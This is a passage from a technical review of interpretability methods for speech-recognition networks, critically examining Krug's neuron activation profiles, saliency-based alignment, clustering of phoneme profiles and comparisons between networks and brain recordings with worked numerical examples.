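| A and C | 0.894 | 0.004 | 1.290 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.166 | 0.121 | 1.685 | 2 |

Subtracting either $\bar A$ or $\bar N$ leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged because it moves all three profiles by the same amount. The cosine distances change because subtraction moves the profiles so that the origin lies among them. Activations are never negative in Krug's hidden layers, so before subtraction all the profiles are within 90 degrees of one another and no cosine distance can exceed 1. After subtraction, the profiles can point in any direction.

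Krug concludes that subtraction makes the cosine distances easier to tell apart. The gap between the largest and smallest distances grows from 0.117 to 0.395. But the distance between B and C is more than 30 times the distance between A and C before subtraction, and only 1.3 times afterward. The order of the pairs stays the same, so the same groups still look most alike in this example.

### Why the result is not a Pearson correlation

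The Pearson correlation between two profiles is also a cosine, calculated after subtracting from each profile its own average over the neurons. Baseline subtraction instead makes each neuron's average over the groups zero.

Krug's derivation sets the row averages to zero, but baseline subtraction does not guarantee this. After subtraction, profile A is [−0.47, −0.20], which averages −0.33. With two neurons, removing a row's average always leaves two numbers of equal size and opposite sign. The Pearson distance between two such rows is therefore 0 or 2 (or undefined, if both numbers in a row are zero), so it cannot equal 1.290, 1.499 or 1.685.

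The two measures agree when every profile averages zero over its neurons. They may be close in a layer with thousands of activations if increases in some neurons roughly balance decreases in others. They will differ for a sound that raises activations throughout the layer, because only cosine distance takes the overall rise into account. The mistake does not affect Krug's comparison of phonemes in speech recognisers, which uses Euclidean distance.

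### How much of the spread is arithmetic

Some of the increase in cosine distance would happen whatever the network had learned. After one subtracts $\bar N$, the profiles add up to zero, so they cannot all point in similar directions. Write $P_g$ for the profile of group $g$ after subtraction, and suppose that all $G$ profiles have the same length $r$. Then

$$0 = \Big|\sum_g P_g\Big|^2 = G\,r^2 + r^2\sum_{g\neq h}\cos(P_g,P_h)$$

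The last sum has $G(G-1)$ terms, so the average cosine must be $-1/(G-1)$. For three groups, the average cosine distance is therefore 1.5. The vectors in Krug's example have slightly different lengths (0.51, 0.67 and 0.60), and their average distance is 1.491. The subtraction therefore causes nearly all of the rise in the average. For 61 phonemes whose vectors have equal length, the average distance would be about 1.02. One should thus expect a distance near 1 between two phonemes by default, and only departures from it suggest that the network responds to them in especially similar or different ways.

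The cosines can all be equal. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, as training continues, the centred class averages of classification networks approach equal lengths and equal angles. At that limit, every pair has a cosine of $-1/(G-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can share, as *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) notes. In such a layer, "a" would be as far from "e" as from "t", even though the network could tell all three apart. These results concern classifiers, and a recogniser trained with CTC may not behave the same way.

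Brain researchers have argued over the same subtraction in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated the responses of 100 voxels to faces and houses in two separate sets of measurements. They built in a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of responses to faces, and about 0.3 between all other pairs. Subtracting the average response within each set made the responses to faces and houses in that set exact opposites, as it always does with two conditions. It also made the responses to houses as consistent across the two sets as the responses to faces, although only faces had a reliable signal of their own.

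Garrido and colleagues recommend skipping the subtraction in most cases. They accept that one can still use the subtracted data to tell whether two conditions produce different responses, but not to measure how similar the responses are. They also warn that subtraction can change which pairs appear most similar, especially when some conditions vary much more than others. They allow that removing a shared pattern may be important when it makes all the responses extremely similar, and suggest estimating the pattern with a statistical model. Krug's example resembles that case, since the original cosines are all between 0.88 and 1.

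Lee and Kable (2018), in *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification*, used a similar subtraction to classify brain responses more accurately. They subtracted each voxel's average within a scanner run to remove shifts between runs that the usual way of estimating the responses had introduced. A trained network has no such shifts, so this benefit is not a reason to subtract a baseline from profiles.

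In Krug's example, the cosine distance after subtraction also depends heavily on which groups are included. With B included, the distance between A and C is 1.290. Without B, subtraction makes A and C exact opposites, with a distance of 2. Replacing B with a remote group at [6.6, 5.8] reduces the distance to 0.015. The profiles of A and C before subtraction and the Euclidean distance between them are the same in all three cases. A cosine distance after subtraction is therefore only meaningful together with the list of groups in the baseline.

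### Choosing the groups

Krug uses this dependence. If several groups look almost identical compared with the rest of the data, one can calculate their baseline from those groups alone to bring out the differences between them. For example, differences among the nasals may be hard to see when the baseline also includes vowels and fricatives.

The most common choice is to put each input into exactly one group according to its label, which can be either assigned by a person or predicted by the network. A group of excerpts annotated as /t/ shows how the network responds to that sound, including when its prediction is wrong, while a group of excerpts for which it predicts "t" shows its activations when it produces that output. For the letter recogniser W2L, Krug uses both predicted letters and annotated phonemes. Groups can also be based on information that the network never had to predict, such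 as the speaker's sex.

Grouping inputs by both their annotated and predicted labels helps in studying errors. The simpler grouping splits the inputs with a given prediction into correct and incorrect ones. The finer grouping separates every combination of annotated and predicted label, so one could check whether a /t/ misclassified as /d/ produces activations closer to those of a correctly recognised /t/ or to those of a correctly recognised /d/. With 61 phonemes there are 61 × 61 = 3,721 combinations, and many of the groups would have few members or none.

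Groups may also overlap. One could compare the profile of all fricatives with that of /s/ alone, but if half of the fricative examples are /s/, they also make up half of the fricative profile. Krug accepts that overlapping groups tend to have similar profiles and considers the similarity genuine because the shared examples belong to both groups. This is true, but the overlap creates part of the similarity, so it should not be compared directly with the similarity between groups that share no examples.

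### When the average describes no member

Averaging works best when the members of a group resemble one another. For example, a hypothetical layer might have two neurons, one that responds to /k/ and one that responds to /s/. The letter "c" stands for /k/ in "cat" and /s/ in "city". If half of the examples of "c" produce the activations [4, 0] and the other half produce [0, 4], the profile of "c" is [2, 2], which is 2.83 away from every example. If every example of another letter produces [2, 2], that letter has the same profile as "c", even though no example of "c" produces those activations.

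If 90% of the examples of "c" were pronounced /k/, the profile would be [3.6, 0.4], and the /s/ pronunciation would almost disappear. Krug similarly found that the average spectrogram for the letter "a" in W2L looked more like /ae/, the vowel in "cat", than like /aa/, the vowel in "father", probably because /ae/ was the more common pronunciation. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an automatic procedure lined up some sevens at the bottom of the long stroke and others near the top, so their average showed two sevens, one above the other.

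For this reason, Krug prefers individual phonemes to broad groups such as vowels, but has no way to measure in advance whether a group is suitable. Variance is of limited use for this because it does not show whether a group's members form one loose cluster or two tight ones. It also differed little between the twelve TIMIT phonemes for which Krug reports it, with the median variance of the spectrogram values between 10.8 and 12.9.

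A clustering algorithm can also divide a broad group into narrower ones. Krug notes that clustering the inputs is unreliable because inputs with similar values may represent different things. Clustering the activations of a deeper layer may work better, but only if the network has learned meaningful concepts, which is what the profiles are supposed to test.

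## Lining up sounds in time and keeping what affects the output

A profile can also fail when every member of a group contains the same sound, but at a different time. Suppose a filter outputs 10 for a single time step whenever it meets the burst of a /t/. If the burst falls on the same step in every excerpt, the profile has a peak of 10. If it falls on any of 20 steps equally often, the profile has a plateau of 0.5 instead. In general, if $s(t)$ is the filter's response to the sound and $p(\tau)$ is the share of excerpts in which the sound comes $\tau$ steps late, the average response is

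$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\, s(t-\tau)$$

This is a blurred copy of the response. A blur of a few steps preserves a 15-step vowel but not a one-step burst.

EEG researchers know when they played the click, but Krug has to rely on the network for timing, and the timing of a CTC network's outputs is unreliable. Such a network typically outputs long runs of blanks with a brief spike for each label. An example in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021) has one "a" among 99 blanks. *Improving Frame-level Classifier for Word Timings with Non-peaky CTC* (2023) reports that one recogniser's spikes came on average about a quarter of the way through the word. *Segmentation-free Goodness of Pronunciation* (2025) warns that using a CTC network to match a known transcript to a recording can distort the timing.

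### Centring on the most salient moment

Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, assumed that a letter occurs at the moment that matters most to the network's prediction of it. Their method, normalized averaging of aligned inputs (NAvAI), finds that moment in each spectrogram excerpt, crops one side of the excerpt to centre it, and averages all excerpts with the same predicted letter. It then subtracts the average over all letters. They tested the method on a network related to W2L and trained on LibriSpeech, leaving out excerpts where the network predicted a blank.

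They compared three ways to pick the moment: the highest gradient, the lowest gradient and the highest LRP relevance. The lowest gradient is a candidate because a network that is almost certain of a letter can hardly become more certain. Its gradients are then mostly negative, and the most negative ones mark where a small increase in energy would most weaken the prediction.

Without alignment, the averages for all letters looked much the same, with little more than a change between high and low energy near the centre. After alignment by either gradient, the average for "a" had two formants, at about 700 and 2,700 Hz, and the average for "t" had a short burst of energy across all frequencies. Alignment by LRP preserved the formants but spread them out in time, and the burst in the "t" disappeared, as would be expected from a blur. Krug and Stober concluded that LRP had not aligned the letters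 properly.

The pattern for "a" lay to the right of the centre even with the gradients. A displacement that is the same in every excerpt moves the average without blurring it, but this one sometimes varies. In one excerpt that the network labelled "a", the gradient was strongest at the start of the utterance, across all frequencies, instead of on the formants.

### Sorting the activations instead

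NAvAI averages only spectrograms. For the hidden layers, Krug's 2018 paper *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* used profiles that ignore time. The method averages the unaligned feature maps and then sorts the values in each averaged map by size, as *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* later explained. Maps with the averages [0, 3, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 3] both become [0, 0, 1, 3].

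Sorting preserves how strongly each filter responds but loses the order, so a sudden rise in activation looks the same as a sudden fall. Because it is done after averaging, it also cannot undo the blur that averaging causes. If a filter outputs [3, 0, 0, 0] for one excerpt and [0, 0, 3, 0] for another, the average is [1.5, 0, 1.5, 0], and sorting cannot recover the 3. Sorting each excerpt before averaging would have kept it.

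### Alignment in the hidden layers

GradNAP, which Krug and Stober introduced in 2020, extended alignment to the hidden layers. Let $A_{c,t}$ be the activation of feature map $c$ at step $t$, and let $S_{c,t}$ be its saliency for the predicted letter. The method centres a layer's activations on the step

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\ \max_c\ |S_{c,t}|\,A_{c,t}$$

The score multiplies the gradient by the activation because an output can be very sensitive to a neuron that is barely active. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of 5 scores 0.5, while one with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1 scores 4. Ranking by gradient alone would put the first neuron higher.

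For spectrograms, Krug and Stober used the gradient alone. They had rescaled each spectrogram so that zero meant average energy, and multiplying the gradient by the spectrogram values would have discarded the parts with average energy.

SNAP, the 2021 version, keeps the product and adds two refinements. It cuts the recording into excerpts exactly as long as the receptive field, so that only the central output step can use the whole excerpt, and calculates the saliency of the highest score at that step. It also averages each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring saliencies, because gradients often have isolated spikes. In a spectrogram, the neighbours are adjacent times and frequencies. In a hidden layer, half of each block comes from the next feature map, so the smoothed values depend slightly on the arbitrary order of the feature maps.

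By 2024, Krug described the alignment as using saliency without the activation. Taking absolute values, smoothing, and averaging over the feature maps at each step had become options. With absolute values and averaging, the rule for $C$ feature maps is

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\ \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |S_{c,t}|$$

This picks a step that matters across the whole layer and does not depend on the order of the feature maps.

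The shift itself is the same in both versions. If the layer has $T$ steps, with the middle at $t_m$, and $\Delta = t^* - t_m$, the aligned activations are

$$\tilde A_{c,t} = \begin{cases} A_{c,\,t+\Delta} & \text{if } 1 \le t+\Delta \le T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, if the most salient moment lies 30 steps after the middle of a spectrogram excerpt, the method removes the first 30 steps and adds 30 columns of zeros at the end. It shifts the saliencies by the same amount. It shifts only along time, because moving activations from one feature map to another would make the filters impossible to identify.

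The added zeros count toward the average, so if a quarter of a group's excerpts have a padded zero at some step, the average there is only three quarters of what the real activations would give. On the logarithmic scale of a spectrogram, zero does not mean silence, which is why the NAvAI pattern for "a" had misleadingly high values near its left edge. Dividing by the number of real values at each step would remove the problem. SNAP leaves the zeros in and relies on its saliency mask to hide them.

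SNAP also treats the output layer differently: it takes the final scores before softmax, the function that recognisers usually use to convert them into probabilities. After softmax, a confident network gives nearly 1 to one label and nearly 0 to the rest. Any two such outputs with different labels are the same distance apart, about 1.41, so comparing them shows only that the labels differ.

### The saliency mask

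Alignment decides where a profile is centred. GradNAP and SNAP then use the saliencies a second time, to shrink the parts of the profile that hardly affect the output. The method first averages the absolute saliencies over the group, scales the result to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the profile by it:

$$\bar S_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}|S_l(x)| \qquad M_G = \frac{\bar S_G - \min \bar S_G}{\max \bar S_G - \min \bar S_G} \qquad P_G^{\text{masked}} = P_G \cdot M_G$$

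Here $P_G$ is the aligned profile after baseline subtraction, and the multiplication is element-wise. If a profile is [2.0, −1.0, 0.5] and the average saliencies are [0.1, 0.3, 0.5], the mask is [0, 0.5, 1] and the masked profile is [0, −0.5, 0.5].

Krug and Stober scale the saliencies instead of subtracting an average over all the data because they want a saliency of zero to keep its meaning, but the scaling does not quite achieve this. In the example, the first neuron's saliency is a fifth of the highest one, but the mask removes the neuron entirely because its saliency is the lowest. The mask would also be the same if all the saliencies were ten times larger, so it shows only which neurons matter more than others within one group and layer.

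### Handwritten digits in random positions

Krug first tested the alignment on pictures, because anyone can judge an average picture of a digit. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each centred in a 28 × 28 picture. Krug placed each digit at a random position in an empty 56 × 56 picture and trained a small convolutional network, which classified 96% of the test pictures correctly.

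Without alignment, the averages of the ten digits showed no recognisable shapes. Krug then centred every picture on its most salient point, this time both horizontally and vertically. The 0 and the 1 became recognisable in the plain average. The 3 and the 4 were still round blots, but subtracting the baseline revealed the gaps between their strokes. The 2 was off-centre because the network was most sensitive to its bottom right corner, where the lower stroke ends.

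The 7 had two such points, which produced the double seven mentioned earlier. The 9 was unrecognisable. Krug suspects that the network learned features only for 0 to 8 and labelled everything else 9, although people also write nines in many different ways. The network still classified 94.75% of the test nines correctly, so good accuracy does not guarantee a usable alignment.

Alignment also reduced the number of pictures needed. For the digit 0, averaging a random 1.8% of the aligned pictures gave a result very similar to averaging all of them. Without alignment, only the largest subset Krug tried, 56.2%, came close.

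A poorly chosen centre causes more trouble with speech than with digits. The area around each digit is empty, so the centre still lies on or near the digit. A 1.65-second excerpt of speech contains some 20 phonemes, so the centre usually falls on a different phoneme from the intended one.

### The test against TIMIT's labels

*Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* uses TIMIT's hand-made labels to check which sound the alignment selects. It compares the phoneme the network predicted for each excerpt with the labelled phoneme at the excerpt's centre, before and after alignment. The test uses the two phoneme recognisers, W2P_shallow with six layers and W2P with twelve. Perfect alignment would produce a match in only 93.6% of excerpts, because the predicted phoneme does not occur in the rest.

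| | W2P_shallow | W2P |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted phoneme at the centre before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Predicted phoneme at the centre after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Predicted phoneme within 16 ms of the centre after alignment | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average offset after alignment | 26 ms | 37 ms |
| Phonemes aligned exactly in most of their excerpts | 44 | 25 |

The offset is the time between the chosen moment and the nearest point where the predicted phoneme occurs. Krug considers small offsets acceptable because they blur the average only slightly.

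No chance level is given for the test, but one can estimate it. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) reports an average length of 78 ms for the labelled segments in its TIMIT recordings. A random point in W2P's receptive field would therefore fall on a given phoneme about 5% of the time, and a random point in W2P_shallow's shorter field about 10% of the time. After alignment, both networks are far above these levels.

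Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on a different recogniser, built with the Kaldi toolkit. They ranked the segments of a recording by their importance for each phoneme using LIME, which silences random segments and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The top-ranked segment was the labelled one in 40% of cases, compared with at most 3% for a random ranking. Silencing only segments near the phoneme raised this to 49%. A third version used equal 70 ms slices instead of TIMIT's segments and reached 86%, partly because many phonemes overlapped two slices and either counted as correct. Gradients therefore locate phonemes about as well as a method that alters the sound, although the recognisers and scoring differ too much for a close comparison.

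The rise from under 4% is weaker evidence of the benefit of alignment than it seems, because a network that output every phoneme exactly 200 ms early would score close to zero before alignment even though its excerpts were already lined up with each other. W2P appears to be such a case. Alignment shifted its average spectrograms for /aa/ and /t/ without changing their shape, and the heavy padding on the right means that the salient moment usually came after the centre. In W2L, by contrast, the averages for "a" and "t" looked almost identical before alignment and clearly different afterwards.

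W2L predicts letters, and an "a" can correctly fall on several phonemes, so the model cannot be scored in the same way. The phoneme labels still give some support for the alignment. Excerpts for which W2L predicted "b" rarely had /b/ or its closure /bcl/ at the centre before alignment, but most did afterwards.

The variation in the phoneme's position between excerpts would be a better measure than the score at the centre, because this variation blurs an average. It would also show whether aligning W2P's excerpts made them more or less consistent.

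### Overfitting or context?

Krug attributes W2P's lower score to overfitting. A network that has memorised its training sentences can output the right phoneme without relying on the sound, so its most salient moment may lie elsewhere. On this view, the alignment works and shows a fault in the network. But if a high score is taken as support for the method and a low score is blamed on the network, no result could count against the method.

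The error rates only weakly support this explanation. Both networks overfit badly, and W2P makes only about 4% more errors than W2P_shallow on new sentences, which seems too small to explain why exact alignments fall by a third.

W2P also has a receptive field more than twice as long, covering about 21 average phonemes instead of 10. It may identify a phoneme partly from its neighbours, since some sounds reliably follow others. The offsets fit this explanation. W2P places 21.7 percentage points more of its excerpts outside the 16 ms window than W2P_shallow does, yet its average offset is only 11 ms longer. If the other excerpts behave alike in both networks, the additional misses are about 50 ms from the phoneme. That is less than the length of an average segment, so many would fall on an adjacent sound.

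Krug considered this possibility for the closures, which include six of W2P's seven worst-aligned symbols. A network could learn to recognise /pcl/ from the /p/ that follows it. But the phonemes that most often appeared at the salient moment did not show this pattern, and Krug found no other correlation that made sense. This is evidence against the simplest form of the context explanation, though a network could also combine several neighbouring sounds in a way that a list of the most frequent phonemes would not reveal.

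A longer receptive field may also lower the score even if the model doesn't use context, because there are more places where a stray gradient could exceed the one on the phoneme. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues let LIME silence segments anywhere in the recording, its accuracy fell from 49% to 40%.

W2P and W2P_shallow differ in depth, receptive field and number of weights (about 26 million versus 3.4 million), so comparing them cannot show which of these explanations is right. A twelve-layer network with shorter filters, trained on the same sentences, could match the receptive field of W2P_shallow. If it also aligned poorly, overfitting would be the more likely cause.

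### How gradients can shape the result

Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test showed that the plain gradient depends on what a network has learned. But using the gradient to select evidence can still produce patterns that come from the selection itself. If feature maps contain 103 steps of pure noise, the highest value in each map is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Centring every map on its highest value and averaging them therefore produces a sharp peak of that height in the middle, with almost nothing on either side.

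GradNAP and SNAP centre hidden layers on a product that includes the activation, so strong activations near the centre are partly a result of the method. In 2020, Krug and Stober found second-layer responses to /AE/ and /T/ close to the centre, and took this as a sign that the network uses the phoneme itself rather than its context. The alignment would have moved the strongest relevant response to the centre even if the network used the context.

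They also observed that profiles fall to zero away from the centre, and inferred that the network does not use its whole receptive field. Averaging could also explain this, and more simply. The sounds before and after a phoneme vary from excerpt to excerpt, so their average approaches the baseline, and subtracting the baseline leaves a value near zero even where the network depends on those sounds. The saliencies of individual excerpts before alignment would be better evidence of how much of the receptive field the network uses.

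Removing the baseline also removes any central peak that all groups share, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the shape of any one profile. These comparisons can still mislead, because some phonemes align worse than others. Poor alignment blurs a profile, which flattens it and brings it closer to the baseline. Two poorly aligned phonemes can therefore have similar profiles, and the six closures that W2P aligned badly might look like a phonetic category for this reason alone.

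Masking can also change the distance between groups. Each group has its own mask, so two groups with the same profile, [1, 1], end up 1.41 apart if their masks are [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Masking can also make different profiles identical, as with [2, 1] and [−2, 1] when both groups have the mask [0, 1]. Masked profiles compare only the activations that affect the output, so a claim about everything a layer encodes needs unmasked profiles.

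For phonemes in TIMIT, one can avoid gradients by centring each excerpt on the labelled sound and leaving out the mask. Krug recommends using existing alignments wherever possible, and saliency only where there are none.

When Krug and Stober clustered the GradNAPs of a LibriSpeech recogniser, letters and phonemes differed less than they had in the 2018 profiles of the same network, which did not use gradients. They suspected the gradient mask, which scales down many values. But they had also replaced sorting with alignment, and either step could have reduced the differences. They could have found out which by clustering the aligned profiles without the mask.

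## Measuring and drawing the similarity between groups

The 61 phonemes form 1,830 pairs of profiles to compare in every layer. Krug calculates the Euclidean distance between the profiles in each pair and arranges the results in a table with one row and one column per phoneme. Hierarchical clustering turns this table into a tree. It starts with every phoneme in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains.

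Once a cluster has several members, there is more than one way to define its distance from another cluster. Krug uses complete linkage, which is the distance between the two members that are farthest apart:

$$D(C, C') = \max_{p\in C,\ q\in C'} d(p,q)$$

Keeping only the merges below a chosen threshold divides the tree into separate clusters. With complete linkage, no two phonemes in the same cluster are farther apart than the threshold. Distances can be much larger in one layer than in another, so Krug sets the threshold at a percentile of the distances and compares the results for the 87th, 90th, 93rd and 96th percentiles. Even the 96th percentile is below the largest distance, so the phonemes end up in at least two clusters whether or not they form natural categories.

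### The silhouette score

Suppose a layer had only one neuron, with an average activation of 0 for /aa/, 2 for /ae/, 7 for /s/, 8 for /z/ and 11 for /t/. The distance between two phonemes is the difference between their values. The clustering first merges /s/ with /z/ at a distance of 1, then /aa/ with /ae/ at 2. Next, /t/ joins /s/ and /z/ at 4, and the vowels merge with the consonants at 11. A threshold of 5 therefore gives two clusters, one of vowels and one of consonants.

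The silhouette score measures how distinct such clusters are. For each phoneme $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

For /s/, $a$ is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and $b$ is (7 + 5)/2 = 6, so the silhouette is 3.5/6 = 0.58. The other values are 0.77 for /aa/, 0.70 for /ae/, 0.71 for /z/ and 0.65 for /t/. The silhouette score is the average of all five, 0.68. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. A negative silhouette means a phoneme is closer to another cluster than to its own.

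Lowering the threshold to 3 leaves /t/ in a cluster by itself. By convention, the only member of a cluster has a silhouette of 0, and the score falls to 0.56.

A single unusual group can have the opposite effect. If we add a pause with an average activation of 50, each of Krug's four percentiles puts the pause in one cluster and all five phonemes in another. The score rises to 0.73, even though the clusters no longer distinguish vowels from consonants. Krug suspects that the rare letter "j" caused a high score in W2L in this way.

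Adding neurons can also change the score, depending on what the new neurons do. Duplicating every neuron multiplies all the distances by √2, which leaves the score unchanged. But suppose we add five neurons to the original example, each with an activation of √50 for a different phoneme and 0 for the rest. Any two phonemes now differ in two of the new neurons, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the square of their distance. The distance between /aa/ and /ae/ grows from 2 to 10.2, while the distance between /aa/ and /t/ grows only from 11 to 14.9.

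The phonemes still merge in the same order, but the score drops from 0.68 to 0.18, even though the larger layer separates every pair of phonemes better than the original did. A low score can therefore mean that all the phonemes are far apart, and it is risky to compare scores between a layer with hundreds of filters and an output layer with a few dozen.

### Cluster maps

A cluster map shows the distance table as a heatmap, with white for identical profiles and darker red for larger distances. Krug sorts the rows and columns in the order of the tree and draws the tree along both edges. Groups of similar phonemes then appear as pale squares along the diagonal.

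The order of the rows is not unique, because swapping the two branches at any merge leaves the tree unchanged. In the example, /aa/ could end up next to /t/, although these two phonemes are the farthest apart. The colours are therefore a better guide to similarity than the row order, but only within one map, because the same shade can stand for different distances in different layers.

### Correlating two tables of distances

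Readers of a cluster map have to judge for themselves whether the clusters make phonetic sense. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures agreement as a number by correlating the table of distances between the model's activations with a second table of distances between the same items. The second table may come from phonetic features, another network or brain recordings.

Here is the comparison for the five phonemes above. The phonetic distance between two phonemes is the number of features, out of three, on which they differ: whether the sound is a vowel, whether the vocal folds vibrate and whether air flows continuously.

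| Pair | Distance in the layer | Phonetic features that differ |
|---|---|---|
| /s/ and /z/ | 1 | 1 |
| /aa/ and /ae/ | 2 | 0 |
| /z/ and /t/ | 3 | 2 |
| /s/ and /t/ | 4 | 1 |
| /ae/ and /s/ | 5 | 2 |
| /ae/ and /z/ | 6 | 1 |
| /aa/ and /s/ | 7 | 2 |
| /aa/ and /z/ | 8 | 1 |
| /ae/ and /t/ | 9 | 3 |
| /aa/ and /t/ | 11 | 3 |

Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. It is 0.65 here, so pairs that differ in more features tend to be farther apart in the layer. The result depends on the choice of features. Adding tongue position, for example, would separate /aa/ from /ae/. The ten pairs are not independent, because each phoneme appears in four of them, so a standard significance test would overstate the evidence.

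The second table can also come from text. For pairs of utterances, *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) correlated the similarity of a speech network's activations with the similarity of the phoneme transcriptions.

RSA can compare a network with a brain because the two tables have the same size, however many neurons or sensors lie behind them. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) compared audio models with fMRI recordings of people listening to the same sounds. In both tables, the distance between sounds $i$ and $j$ was

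$$D_{ij} = 1 - r(M_i, M_j)$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two responses. Unlike Euclidean distance, this measure does not depend on the overall strength of a response. *Brains on Beats* (2016) had already used RSA to compare the layers of a network with the superior temporal gyrus, a region of the brain involved in hearing.

### A recogniser compared with the auditory cortex

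*On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks* (Wingfield, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares a speech recogniser with human auditory cortex and uses the result to redesign the recogniser. The recogniser has a network that estimates which phoneme is being spoken, given the neighbouring phonemes, and a separate component that assembles these estimates into words. The researchers trained the network on 200 hours of British television.

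The network's input, layer 1, covers 125 ms of sound. Layers 2 to 6 have 1,000 neurons each. Layer 7 is a bottleneck with only 26 neurons, which forces the network to compress the information it passes on. Wingfield and colleagues used the Davies–Bouldin index to measure how well each layer's activations grouped sounds by phoneme and by place and manner of articulation. The index compares the spread within each category with the distance to the nearest other category. It needs no threshold because the categories are already given.

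The bottleneck had the best values of any layer for phonemes, place and manner, although training had not included labels for place or manner. But the bottleneck has only 26 neurons, while the other layers have 1,000 each, which may account for part of the difference.

Sixteen native speakers of British English listened to 400 words spoken by one woman while the researchers measured their brain activity with EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The researchers used MRI scans to estimate where in the auditory cortex the activity arose. For every layer, they calculated a 400 × 400 table of distances between the words at 10 ms intervals. They did the same for small patches of auditory cortex, then correlated the layers' tables with the patches' tables at delays of up to 250 ms, because the brain needs time to respond to a sound.

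In the left hemisphere, the network's input matched activity towards the back of the auditory region at delays of 0 to 70 ms. Layers 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 matched activity in an area further forward, most extensively at about 170 ms. The matching area grew through layer 3, shrank at layer 4 and disappeared at layer 5.

Wingfield and colleagues take this as evidence that the network and the brain process speech in similar stages. However, the input layer also matched the brain, and it holds only the energy in each frequency band. Some of the match in later layers may therefore come from acoustic differences between the words, which both systems preserve, rather than from anything the network learned about speech.

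*Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026) separates sound from language by comparing a network with simulated brain responses to one feature at a time. Simulated responses to the rise and fall of the speaker's loudness were most similar to the first eight layers of a pre-trained model, and to the first six after fine-tuning. For word surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, similarity increased with layer depth and then levelled off.

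### Moving the bottleneck

Since layer 5 did not match the brain, Wingfield and colleagues reasoned that its calculations might be less important for recognising speech, and moved the bottleneck there. For comparison, they trained networks with the bottleneck at layer 4 or 6, and one with no bottleneck. All the networks had about 5 million weights. They tested them on 5.5 hours of television and on the 400 words from the brain study.

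| Layer with the bottleneck | Word error rate, television | Word error rate, 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (original) | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 32.4% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 32.3% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 7.3% |
| none | 32.3% | 5.8% |

Moving the bottleneck to layer 5 reduced the error rate on television by one percentage point. On the 400 words, the improvement was about three words. Wingfield and colleagues consider the gain substantial because the network is no larger than before.

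The results only weakly support the idea that the brain recordings led to a better design. The network without a bottleneck did just as well, so the original bottleneck may have been in a bad place. Placing it at layer 6 was almost as good as placing it at layer 5, even though layer 6 had matched the brain. The recordings did suggest a good position, but there were only a few to choose from, so the researchers could have found it by trying them all.

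### Giving neurons a place on a map

EEG researchers often draw brain activity as a coloured map of the head seen from above. They colour each electrode by its measurement and blend the colours in between. A layer's neurons have no natural positions, so drawing a similar picture of a network requires a way to arrange them.

Fábry (2016), in *Activity of Neural Network in Hidden Layers*, extended Khe Chai Sim's work on drawing the hidden layers of speech networks like brain scans. The layout came from t-SNE, which shows data with many dimensions on a flat surface.

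Before training, Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, arranged the filters of each layer in a grid, 16 × 16 for layers of 256 filters and 64 × 32 for layers of 2,048. To make neighbouring filters alike, they added a term to the training error that used cosine similarity to compare each filter's weights with those of its neighbours in a 3 × 3 block.

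The resulting maps were hard to read because activation did not change smoothly from one filter to the next. Using cosine similarity may have contributed to this, since it ignores the constant that each filter adds to its output. If two filters have the same weights but different constants, one may output zero where the other is active.

Krug and Stober smoothed the maps and looked for the region that responded most strongly to each phoneme. When they generated inputs to excite the filters in that region, these inputs did not look like the phoneme. For /T/, many regions of the map were strongly active, so any one of them probably contained only part of the network's response. They concluded that the features were still spread over too many regions and planned to give neighbouring filters similar activations instead of similar weights.

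### Arranging neurons by their activations

Topographic activation maps arrange the neurons after training, so they also work for existing networks. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) describes each neuron by its profile values for all the groups. With ten groups, a neuron is a point in ten dimensions. For a convolutional filter, the paper uses the profile values at every position in the filter's feature map.

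UMAP, another method for flattening data with many dimensions, then places the neurons on a plane so that those with similar values are close together. This leaves dense clumps with gaps between them. Blending colours across the gaps would be misleading, because a few neurons at the edge of a gap could colour a large part of the map.

To spread the neurons out, Krug and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, in which each neuron is a particle that moves in response to the others. The force between two particles at a distance $d$ on the map is

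$$f(d) = \frac{1.5}{(d+1)^3} - 15\,e^{-d/2}$$

A positive force pulls two neurons together and a negative force pushes them apart. Two neurons in the same place repel each other with a force of 13.5. The repulsion weakens quickly with distance, and beyond about 24 units a slight attraction takes over, which closes gaps. After 1,000 steps, the neurons fill a roughly round area fairly evenly. Since the force depends only on the neurons' positions, the distance between two neurons on the finished map does not measure how similarly they activate.

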